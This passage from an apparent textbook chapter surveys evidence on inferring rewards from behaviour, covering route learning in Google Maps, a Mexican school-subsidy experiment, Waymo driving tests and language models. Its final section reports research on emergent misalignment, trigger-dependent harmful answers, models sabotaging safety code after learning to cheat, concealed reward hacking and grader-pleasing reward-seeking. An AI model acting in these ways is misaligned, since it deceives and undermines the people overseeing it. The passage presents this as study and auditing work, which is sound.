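Indoor robot navigation comes closest to meeting all these needs. The reward is simple (reach the goal quickly), safe demonstrations are easy to record, and a slow robot does little damage. *DexDICE* (2026) tested a related method on a real wheeled robot. One operator recorded 114 runs, including ten that were deliberately fast and possibly unsafe and ten that were slow and safe. The program learned from all 114 and reached the goal in every trial without a violation. A robot that copied only the safe runs took more than twice as long. Having the expert demonstrate both styles gives the program evidence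 about danger that ordinary expert recordings lack. With only about ten trials, though, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in four.

For more dangerous tasks, researchers can use harmless props. *HazardArena* (2026) tests whether a robot arm will carry out hazardous instructions. It uses an unplugged power strip, an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin in place of a baby.

Motorway driving meets some of the requirements. Liu and colleagues describe a simulator, built from recordings of traffic on German motorways, where programs must infer a speed limit of 40 metres per second and a minimum gap of 20 metres. But the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. At the speed limit, a car covers 20 metres in half a second, so a gap that is adequate in slow traffic would be dangerous. Liu and colleagues note that most tests of constraint inference have been in simulation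 and that few researchers have studied how well the constraints carry over to real control tasks.

They also propose medicine as an application, where a program might learn from doctors' records which doses to avoid. Medicine fits the requirements poorly, because a doctor's reward is hard to write down (it balances survival, side effects and the patient's wishes) and a program can't try out doses on patients to find the limits. A drug that doctors never prescribe may be dangerous, but it may also be ineffective, too expensive or simply unfamiliar.

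## Field evidence from travel, economics and driving

Researchers don't know the true reward in field data, as they do in a simulation, so they can check only what people do, or how a program trained on their behaviour performs. For example, they might test whether an inferred reward predicts trips left out of the training data, or how people respond when a price changes. A wrong prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, but a correct one is weaker evidence that the model is right.

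### Learning routes from 110 million trips

The largest published application of IRL suggests routes in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) models the world's roads as about 200 million states, one for each segment, with the turns between them as actions. Every segment has a reward of zero or less, and the trip ends at the destination. The program receives each segment's predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type, and searches for rewards that make the routes people took more probable than the alternatives.

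The researchers trained the program on 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. They removed trips that had loops, had poor GPS signals or were unusually long. The average car trip was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 segments. They tested the program on another 10 million trips from different dates in the same two weeks.

A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the whole route that the person took. The comparison method, which used predicted travel time plus hand-set penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, was correct for 42.8% of car trips worldwide. The learned reward was correct for 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, also describes a 24% relative improvement for mopeds and other two-wheelers as global. However, the researchers had no worldwide data for these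 vehicles and measured the improvement in nine cities, where the share of correct routes rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

No program could score 100% on this measure. If 60% of drivers between two places take the main road and 40% take a side road, a program that suggests one route can match at most 60% of them. The researchers also measured how much the suggested and actual routes overlapped, and found that the overlap rose from 69.1% to 72.1% worldwide. Many of the routes that didn't match exactly were therefore still similar.

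### Which model of the driver predicts best

The study also compared behavioural models using data from real people. The table shows the percentage of trips in the nine cities that each method matched exactly. The four learned methods use the same form of reward but differ in their assumptions about how drivers choose.

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 | 45.1 |
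| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Learned, assuming drivers take the best route | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Learned, assuming Boltzmann-rational drivers | 49.9 | 55.5 |
| Learned, assuming maximum entropy | 50.1 | 54.9 |
| Learned, with a limited planning horizon | 50.3 | 55.6 |

The method that assumes the expert takes the best route did worst of the four, which fits the theorem that the optimality model tolerates no mistakes by the expert. It did better with a simpler form of reward, scoring 48.5% for cars, but still came last.

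The researchers developed the method in the bottom row. It assumes that drivers weigh all the possible routes for the next few segments and then take the best route from there. A horizon of ten segments worked best. Limiting the horizon also made training 70% faster. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way, but a lead of 0.2 percentage points over maximum entropy is weak evidence for that.

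A limited horizon avoids another problem with the maximum entropy model, which gives every possible route some probability, including routes that go round in circles. Suppose a driver who wanders off the direct route always has two segments to choose from, each with a reward of −c. There are 2ⁿ ways to wander for n segments, and each has a weight of $e^{-cn}$, so their total weight is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 2^n e^{-cn} = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \left(2e^{-c}\right)^n$$

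This sum is finite only if c is greater than log 2, or about 0.69. If c is smaller, the number of longer routes grows faster than their weights shrink, and the model predicts a driver who never arrives. The researchers had this problem in training when rewards came close to zero, and had to choose the starting values and stopping point carefully to avoid it.

### What a road's score contains

Almost all of the model's 360 million parameters are separate scores for individual road segments. The program matched 46.3% of car trips in the nine cities when its reward used only features such as surface and speed limit. It matched 49.3% when only the separate scores were added to the old method's travel times and penalties, and 50.3% when it used both the features and the scores. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning which particular roads people use. A road's score doesn't show why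 people like that road or how they would treat a new one.

The scores are still more useful than a copied policy. Which way a driver turns at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of copied behaviour would need an entry for each of about 40,000 trillion combinations of segment and destination. One reward per segment works for every destination, because ordinary route-finding software can add up the rewards along each possible route. This supports the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, at least when the goal changes and the roads stay the same.

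The models transferred less well to other places. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and models did worse outside their own region. Drivers' tastes may differ between regions, or the same feature may mean different things. For example, an unpaved road may be an ordinary street in one country and a farm track in another.

In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private property because it had a gate, though the gate was almost never closed. The old method sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. In the trips the program learned from, people regularly drove through the gate, so it learned a large positive correction for that segment. The correction offsets the map's error and doesn't imply that drivers like the gate. If the owner began to close the gate, the program would keep sending drivers there until it learned from new trips.

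The same thing could happen if the road really were private and many drivers ignored the sign. The trips alone can't show whether the map is wrong or the drivers are breaking a rule. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, recommend removing illegal and impossible moves from the program's options instead of giving them large penalties. That would stop a program from learning to trespass, but in Nottingham it would have made the mistaken detour permanent, so someone has to find out whether the restriction is real.

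### Whose preferences the trips record

All the trips came from people using Google's navigation, so the app had already suggested a route. Tran and colleagues point out that such routes need not reveal the preferences of the population. A driver who follows every instruction will appear to prefer whatever the app suggested. If the old method supplied those suggestions, such drivers would have raised the old method's score, so they can't explain why the learned reward did better. But the learned reward would still partly reflect their obedience rather than their preferences.

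The researchers acknowledge that even after they cleaned the data, the program will learn "some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences". Barnes reports that the new model also brought improvements in live experiments with users, but gives no figures. The published numbers show that the program predicts routes better, but they don't measure whether people who followed its suggestions were more satisfied or arrived more safely.

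The test also involved very little change, since roads and prices are mostly the same from one week to the next. A program can therefore predict next week's trips without knowing how drivers would respond to a toll. Tran and colleagues describe a study of Shanghai taxis that went further by testing a learned reward on destinations left out of the training data. They find little evidence so far on how well such models predict responses to real policy changes or transfer from one road network to another.

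Their example of a parent's commute shows why a change could make the predictions wrong. The parent has to get a child to school by a fixed time and then go to work, and avoids a toll road. The parent may object to the price or not know about the road, the road may not pass the school, or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible reward can represent any of these as a dislike of the road, but only a parent who objected to the price would switch to it if the toll were halved.

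Researchers often use such choices to calculate what people's time is worth. Suppose a £2 toll saves ten minutes and half of all drivers pay it. If drivers are otherwise alike, the typical driver values a minute at about 20p, or £12 an hour. But the route data would look the same if employers refunded the toll for half of those who pay. In that case, only one in three of the drivers spending their own money pays, so most of them must value their time at less than £12 an hour.

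Even a correct reward can give a wrong forecast when many people respond at once. When a bridge closes, each driver may prefer a side street that takes five minutes, but that street may take twenty if a thousand drivers choose it. Predicting the new traffic requires a model of congestion as well as the drivers' rewards.

### A school subsidy as a test

Economists have tested inferred preferences against larger changes. Their *structural models*, like IRL, infer the preferences that make the observed choices most probable. Economists usually build these models to predict the effect of a policy before a government introduces it.

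Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, provided an unusually good test. It paid poor families whose children attended school regularly, and paid the most for grades 7 to 9, when many children left to work. The government randomly assigned 320 of 506 rural villages to receive the payments and used the other 186 as a comparison. Families received $55 a month on average, about a quarter of their income, and more than three-quarters of the payment depended on school attendance.

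Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the effect of the payments using data from families who had received nothing, both in the comparison villages and in the other villages before the payments started. In their model, a couple decides when to have children and how each child up to age 15 spends their time. The parents value their children's schooling, their own leisure and what the household can buy, including with a working child's wages.

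No family in these data had ever received a school subsidy, so the model's estimate of a subsidy's effect had to come from differences in the wages children could earn. A family gives up that wage when the child goes to school, so the wage works like a subsidy in reverse. The following example, with made-up amounts in pesos, shows how one family's behaviour can be used to predict another's.

| | Other income | Child's wage | Subsidy | Money if the child attends school | Money if the child works |
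|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family with a subsidy | 200 | 80 | 30 | 230 | 280 |
| Family without one | 230 | 50 | 0 | 230 | 280 |

Both families choose between school with 230 pesos and work with 280. If they have the same preferences and don't care where the money comes from, they should make the same choice. An economist can therefore predict the subsidised family's choice by observing unsubsidised families like the one in the bottom row.

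Todd and Wolpin report that the model's predictions were close to the effects the experiment measured. They reach the same conclusion in the published version (2006).

The comparison would be misleading if families in the other villages had expected to join the programme later, since they might have kept their children in school to prepare for it. Todd and Wolpin noted that administrators took care not to tell these families about the programme. They also reasoned that any such expectation would have affected behaviour in 1998 but not in 1997, before the programme began. The model fitted both years about equally well, so they found no strong evidence that families had expected to join. Another group of economists, who modelled the same programme differently, found mixed evidence.

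### Why a forecast is a stronger test than a good fit

Economists usually try several versions of a model and keep one that fits their data, so a close fit to the same data is poor evidence that the model is right. Data from the villages that received the subsidy provide a better test if the economist hasn't used them to choose the model. In a later survey, *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) explain that random assignment makes the two groups of families alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so if the forecast fails, the model is at fault. How accurate a forecast must be to pass is still a matter of judgement.

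The idea is older than the Mexican study. In 1977, Daniel McFadden and colleagues compared a pre-opening forecast of demand for San Francisco's BART rail system with its later ridership. In 1985, David Wise used data on families who had received no housing subsidy to predict how an experimental subsidy would affect others.

Such models have a mixed record. Todd and Wolpin cite a study of a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire. A model in which workers planned ahead predicted the departures better than a purely statistical model. In Wolpin's earlier work with Michael Keane on young men's careers, the structural model forecast white-collar employment better but blue-collar employment worse. A version in which the men did not think ahead gave implausible forecasts. Non-experimental estimates of how strongly people adjust their working hours to tax rates were somewhat higher than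 estimates from American experiments in the 1970s that guaranteed poor families an income.

### What a correct forecast leaves open

The Mexican result is good evidence that parents weighed a subsidy against a child's wages roughly as the model assumed, but much weaker evidence about why parents value school. In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents value a child's schooling directly, whereas the other group of economists assumed that parents choose schooling to maximise the child's lifetime income.

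Suppose one parent values a month of school at 60 pesos for its own sake, and another values it at 60 pesos because it will help the child earn more later. If the child can earn 80 pesos a month, both parents send the child to work. With a subsidy of 30 pesos, school is worth 90 to each parent, so both choose school. Researchers can't distinguish the two parents from these choices. But if wages for educated workers fall by half, school is worth only 60 pesos to the second parent, even with the subsidy, and that parent sends the child back to work while the first keeps the child in school.

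The effect of a subsidy is particularly safe to predict, like the effect of the toll on the left turn in the theorems on rational experts. The experiment therefore tested the assumptions about behaviour and money, but it couldn't identify the true reward. Predicting the effect of a change in what schooling leads to would be less safe, like predicting the effect of re-routing the roads.

The assumption that a peso has the same effect whether it comes from a school grant or from wages could also have failed. Parents may, for instance, think of the grant as the child's and treat wages as part of the household budget. Todd and Wolpin had to make this assumption because they used no data from after the payments began. The other group used such data and could let the two effects differ.

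After checking the model, Todd and Wolpin used it to compare untried policies, such as a bonus for finishing junior secondary school or an income payment with no attendance requirement. They also found a subsidy schedule that the model predicted would increase schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment gives less direct support to forecasts for policies that differ more from the one it tested.

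Many policies never get even that much testing. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had changed too little to show what a large cut would do. The economists inferred people's preferences under the existing tax, then simulated a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol. Their model predicted that this could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to simulated crash tests, because both are cheaper than the real trial. However, economists have no second Denmark on which to check their predictions, as a car maker can check a simulated crash against a real one.

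In some field data the goal is known, so researchers can use behaviour to infer people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis that assigns the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, where players aim their serves can reveal how likely they think each serve is to succeed. Parents' choices about school are harder to interpret because they depend on both the parents' goals and their beliefs about what school will lead to.

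### Copied drivers in difficult traffic

In an *open-loop* test, a driving program predicts what a human driver did next in a recording, and its predictions don't affect what it sees afterwards. In a *closed-loop* test, the program controls the car. Only closed-loop testing can reveal the build-up of errors that is a problem in behaviour cloning.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran closed-loop tests at the self-driving car company Waymo. Their data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. In the simulator, the program drove one car while the other vehicles and pedestrians moved exactly as recorded. A scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

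To test how the programs coped with rare and dangerous situations, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which scenes would lead to a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's own planning programs drove through them. They ranked the scenes by this prediction and used the hardest 1%, about 1,200 scenes, for testing.

They compared four ways of training a driver:

- **Behaviour cloning** predicts the human driver's steering and acceleration.
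- **MGAIL** is a variant of GAIL that practises in the simulator.
- **Penalties only** uses reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward and no human examples.
- **Imitation with penalties** combines behaviour cloning with the same hand-written reward.

The penalties are very simple. One begins when the car is less than a metre from another vehicle and grows as the gap closes, reaching 1 point at contact. The other begins when the car is less than a metre inside the edge of the road. It reaches 1 point at the edge and 2 points a metre beyond it, and stops growing there. Neither refers to traffic lights or lanes. For the combined method, the program maximises

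$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

where R is the sum of the two penalties, counted as negative rewards, and λ sets the importance of imitating people. In familiar situations both terms guide the program. In situations that the recordings don't cover, it has to rely mainly on the penalties.

The table gives the percentage of scenes with a failure after training on the hardest 10% of scenes. The last column compares the program's distance along the route with the human's, averaged over the full test set.

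| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 97 |
| Penalties only | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 71 |
| Imitation with penalties | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 88 |

In the hardest scenes, adding the penalties reduced failures by 38% compared with MGAIL, the better of the two imitators, and by more than half compared with plain cloning. That is roughly 20 fewer failures than MGAIL in about 1,200 scenes. In one scene, MGAIL's car hit a pedestrian who was getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined program left enough room.

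Across the full range of scenes, however, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combined program. Its lead there was larger when both trained on all the scenes instead of the hardest tenth, with failure rates of 2.5% for MGAIL and 3.4% for the combined program. Imitation therefore matched or beat the combined method in ordinary traffic, where the recordings contain plenty of examples, but did worse in the dangerous scenes that matter most for safety.

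The combined program also drove a shorter distance, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress made the car cover much more distance without a large loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe. With only penalties, the car was slowest and also swerved and accelerated abruptly.

Changing the training data helped almost as much as adding a reward. Behaviour cloning failed in 9.7% of the hardest scenes when trained on all 6.4 million scenes, and in 5.8% when trained on only 400,000 difficult ones. Training it on just 40,000 very difficult scenes raised the failure rate to 7.7%, but the combined program failed in only 3.6% after training on the same set. A program seems to need a great many human examples to learn to avoid collisions from imitation alone, and far fewer when collisions are penalised.

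### What the penalties left out

Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures by MGAIL and 40 by the combined program to see what had gone wrong.

| Type of failure | MGAIL | Imitation with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something at the side | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 2 | 1 |
| Moved into another lane and collided | 0 | 7 |
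| Hit by a vehicle that was following its recording | 6 | 15 |

MGAIL tended to make small errors of position. It had learned to drive like a person, and a car that scrapes a parked van looks almost the same as one that misses it by a few centimetres. The combined program made fewer of these errors, but seven of its failures came from moving into another lane. The penalties didn't cover lanes, so the program could learn to stay in its lane only from the human examples, and the penalties sometimes led it to depart from those examples. A hand-written reward can therefore cause new faults while fixing the ones its author thought of.

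The last row shows a weakness of the simulator. The other vehicles can't react, so if the program slows down where the human driver didn't, the car behind may run into it. A real driver would often have braked, so some of these failures would not happen on a road. The simulator may also hide problems, because it can't show how other drivers would respond to unusual driving. Lu and colleagues kept the scenes to ten seconds partly to limit these effects, and suggest using simulated road users that react.

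None of these programs was close to ready for the road. A failure in 2.5% of ten-second scenes is about one every seven minutes, though the simulator may have caused some of them. The full test set had 10,000 scenes, or about 28 hours of driving, which is far too little to measure events as rare as a careful driver's serious accidents.

The study's main improvement came from a reward that engineers wrote by hand, so it also doesn't test whether IRL can discover what drivers want. Drivers want to avoid collisions, but the programs that learned only from their driving didn't learn to avoid them well enough, and two short formulas supplied much of what was missing. When people can state part of their intent this easily, writing it down may be safer than inferring it.

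Engineers can also keep a rule outside the learned program. Lu and colleagues mention systems in which a separate layer of hand-written rules can override a learned driver to keep the car safe, and say their own method could work with one. Like a hard constraint, an override applies no matter how large the reward for progress is, but it protects only against the dangers its rules cover.

Designs still vary widely. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) discuss the range in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that uses Waymo's cars as one of its examples of robots in use. The approaches they describe run from separately engineered stages for perception, planning and control to a single trained model that turns sensor data directly into actions. They write that combining the two is often valuable in practice, in proportions that depend on the application.

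## Evidence from language models

Developers first train a language model by imitation. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are the people who wrote the text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers continue training on a smaller set of sample conversations, so that the model imitates a helpful assistant rather than just any writer.

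The people who wrote the pretraining text have no common aim, unlike the drivers in Waymo's recordings, who all wanted to reach their destinations without a collision. A doctor, a novelist inventing a murderer and a con artist all count as experts in pretraining, and the model's loss falls when it predicts any of their writing better.

### Copying people's mistakes

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on questions where imitating people well conflicts with what users want. Some people answer its 817 questions wrongly because of a false belief, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they had become better at reproducing common mistakes.

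That pattern no longer holds. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on such questions after pretraining, but improved greatly after further training on people's judgements of its answers. A high score now means less because the questions and answers have been public for five years, and many models have probably been trained on them.

Developers train most chat models partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Fitting the reward model is a form of reward inference, with the human raters as the experts. It usually assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational, which means that the more two answers differ in reward, the more likely a rater is to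 prefer the better one. If raters tend to prefer long or agreeable answers, the reward model learns that preference too.

### Bad examples that spread

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

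The 6,000 examples fit several accounts of what their author wanted. The author may have wanted an assistant that writes flawed code, one that harms its users whenever it can, or one that doesn't care about quality. These accounts predict the same replies to the coding requests but different replies on other subjects.

Betley and colleagues used a second dataset to test whether the context decides between them. They kept the assistant's flawed code but changed the user's request, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples gave almost no harmful answers to the open questions. The assistant's actions were the same in both datasets, so the difference in the models' answers had to come from what the requests implied about the assistant's motive.

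This can happen without the model reasoning about anyone's motives. Researchers at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened an internal pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, and that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to add a penalty for changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned to be harmful in general, which fitted the examples more efficiently. This case weakens the hope that a preference for simple explanations will lead a learner to the intended one.

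Later work changed the context on purpose. Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples. When they left the instruction out after training, the model replied in English, but in capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did less to make it a habit. This method, called *inoculation prompting*, also works for harmful habits. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and it went on to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Adding one line to the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable reduced such wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

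In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the training examples had flawed code only when the request contained a certain tag. The resulting model gave harmful answers about half the time with the tag and almost never without it, so a test without the tag would have missed the problem. Jan Dubiński and colleagues warned in 2026 that common remedies for emergent misalignment can also hide it, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

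### Inferring what training rewarded

If a model can pick up a goal that its developers didn't intend, they need a way to find out which goal it has. Several research groups have tried IRL, with the trained language model now in the role of the expert. RLHF makes this easier than inferring a driver's reward, because developers know roughly how the reward produced the behaviour. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model π₀. The best possible result of such training is

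$$\pi_E(o\mid p) = \frac{\pi_0(o\mid p)\,e^{R(p,o)/\beta}}{Z(p)}, \quad\text{so}\quad R(p,o) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_E(o\mid p)}{\pi_0(o\mid p)} + \beta \log Z(p)$$

where p is the prompt, o is the reply and Z(p) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If we treat the whole reply as one action, no later states exist, so potential shaping can't move reward between them. The only unknown left is one constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the choice of reply.

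But the right-hand side of the second equation contains only probabilities of replies, so it is another log-probability reward, like the one that fitted the junction perfectly and failed when the council re-routed the roads. It describes how training changed the model's replies to the prompts an auditor tried. To predict anything else, the auditor has to assume that the same features matter there.

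In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested reward inference on models whose training goal they knew. They trained small language models to continue provocative prompts, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. For each prompt, they collected one continuation of about 20 tokens from the original model and one from the trained model. The auditing program had to infer the reward from these pairs alone.

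In the first of three stages, the program computes a range of plausible rewards. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is the language model's own numerical summary of the text. It then updates an initial guess about the weights:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o_i^+) - \phi(o_i^-))}}$$

Here o⁺ comes from the trained model, o⁻ comes from the original, and α sets how consistently the trained model's text should score higher. The spread of the result plays the part of the feasible reward set. With a model of one billion parameters, the average inferred reward preferred the trained model's text in 75% of pairs, and with eight billion it did so in 77%. A perfect score was probably out of reach, because the original models wrote toxic text only 12% to 26% of the time even on high-risk prompts, so many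 pairs contained nothing toxic. On single texts the reward did better. Given one toxic and one harmless text, it ranked them correctly 83% of the time with the smaller model and 92% with the larger. (This measure is called AUC, and guessing scores 50%.)

The second stage checks the uncertainty. The program processes the data in five rounds, and the range of plausible weights narrowed in each one. Bou and colleagues regard this as direct evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking, but the calculation can exaggerate how much it shrank. To save computation, the program treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the uncertainty in the others. Suppose insults and swear words always occur together in the text, like the blind corner and its speed-limit sign. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data determine the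 sum to within a variance of 1/99, the true variance of each weight is still about 0.50, but the approximation gives 0.01.

Bou and colleagues also inserted irrelevant marker words into prompts to test whether the program could detect that something was unusual. Its uncertainty about the reward distinguished marked from unmarked outputs with an AUC of 86% to 88%, while the toxicity classifier's scores were close to chance. They report a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and how unusual a text was. A high correlation is almost automatic, because with independent weights the reward's variance is the sum of σᵢ²φᵢ(o)², where σᵢ² is the variance of weight i. This sum grows as the features move away from their average, whatever the true reward is. The check is useful for spotting unfamiliar text, but it would miss a wrong reward on familiar text.

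In the last and most demanding stage, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model with the inferred reward to test whether this made it less toxic. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier itself had. With the reward from the first round, the model began to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words and make no sense. That reward had been fitted to ordinary sentences, but it gave high scores to fragments that no one had written. In a separate comparison, a reward inferred in a single round matched the trained model's preferences on 76% of pairs, compared with 75% for one inferred in five rounds. This suggests that accuracy on recorded pairs is a poor guide to which reward is safe to optimise.

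### Better predictions, and a reward further from the truth

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of known answer. Their method, Failure-Aware IRL, focuses on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It adds a second term to the reward, which is trained only on those pairs, and requires a clearer separation between the two texts. The program can identify the difficult pairs from small differences in score or from labels that mark which texts are toxic. The table shows results for a model with 410 million parameters, using maximum entropy versions of each method. The distance is a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2, where 0 means perfect recovery.

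| Method | AUC (%) | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 88.5 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 90.9 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 92.2 | 0.822 |

The version without labels classified texts best, but its reward was the furthest from the true one. Patel and colleagues say in their discussion that its reward was the closest, which contradicts their results.

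Patel and colleagues also prove that the stricter requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. Any added requirement does this, but it helps only if the true reward meets that requirement. If two texts are equally harmless and the program requires their scores to differ clearly, it excludes the classifier's real scores. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake a near tie for an error, which could explain the larger distance in the bottom row.

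The inferred rewards were still useful for retraining another small model. About 6% of its outputs were toxic after training with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9% with the standard reward and 4% with the true reward.

### Taking a learned reward apart

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used five existing reward models, covering qualities such as helpfulness and safety, as the known rewards to recover. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each one. They then gave a separate network a prompt with one reply from the trained model and four from the original, and trained the network to score the trained model's reply highest. The unknown constant Z(p) cancels in this comparison because all five replies answer the same prompt.

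The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons between replies. When Beigi and colleagues trained new models on the inferred rewards, GPT-4 chose the new models' replies over the original models' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same pairs without a separate reward, scored 49.6%, slightly above the 48.1% for the inferred reward. Plain supervised copying scored 38.5%.

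The separate reward is useful because people can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues split its score into thousands of small contributions, each from one learned feature of the text, such as a stock refusal phrase. To find *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the score without improving the answer, they looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of known examples. They then penalised those features and retrained the model. In a model that had become overcautious, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

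The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so an auditor must already know what the model is doing wrong. Beigi and colleagues accept that this limits its use against faults no one has anticipated.

### Why a hidden goal is harder to find

Toxicity is an easy target for IRL because it is visible in the text, it appears in reply to prompts that researchers can choose in advance, and the original model provides a clear contrast. Bou et al. and Patel et al. both use a reward that depends only on the reply. Such a reward can represent a dislike of swear words but not a wish to please whoever is grading, because a reply that pleases one grader may displease another.

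A model might also behave differently when it is being examined. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of a model that exploits known biases in reward models and conceals that it does so. Anthropic had earlier given four teams the original to investigate, as a test of methods for finding hidden objectives. Such a model is a harder test for IRL than a detoxified one, because an auditor also has to explain the model's answers about itself.

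Some goals can't be inferred from ordinary behaviour. If a grader always rewards what the developers want, a model whose goal is to do what the developers want will give the same answers as a model whose goal is a high score from the grader. More recordings of the same kind can't show which goal a model has.

### Changing what a model believes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test for language models similar to taking the sign away from the driver. The test changes what models believe about their graders, where a belief is a claim that a model has absorbed in training and that affects its output. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which behaviour depends on beliefs about what a grader rewards.

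Telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may treat the statement as a trap. In one case, a model chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the claim were true. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences.

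A single belief would also be ambiguous. If a model learns that graders reward a certain style of code and then adopts that style, it may have concluded that users like it too. So the researchers train two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. One learns that the grader G prefers style f and another party D prefers the alternative, and the other copy learns the reverse. Their measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ prefers } f,\; D \text{ prefers not-}f) - \text{rate}_f(G \text{ prefers not-}f,\; D \text{ prefers } f)$$

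where rate is the share of outputs that use f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had no other reason to care about them.

To test the method against known answers, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short programming tasks, the gap pointed to the right party every time. For the model trained to please graders, the gap was 81 percentage points in the comparison with users. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, attributes this to weak training, since the original model already favoured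 graders and the training moved it towards users. That is plausible, but an auditor who didn't know how the model had been trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained two models to cheat on programming tests, and these provided an independent check. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. This matched Redwood's impression that the first had learned to seek reward more strongly.

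The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so better absorption of the documents does not alone explain the growth.

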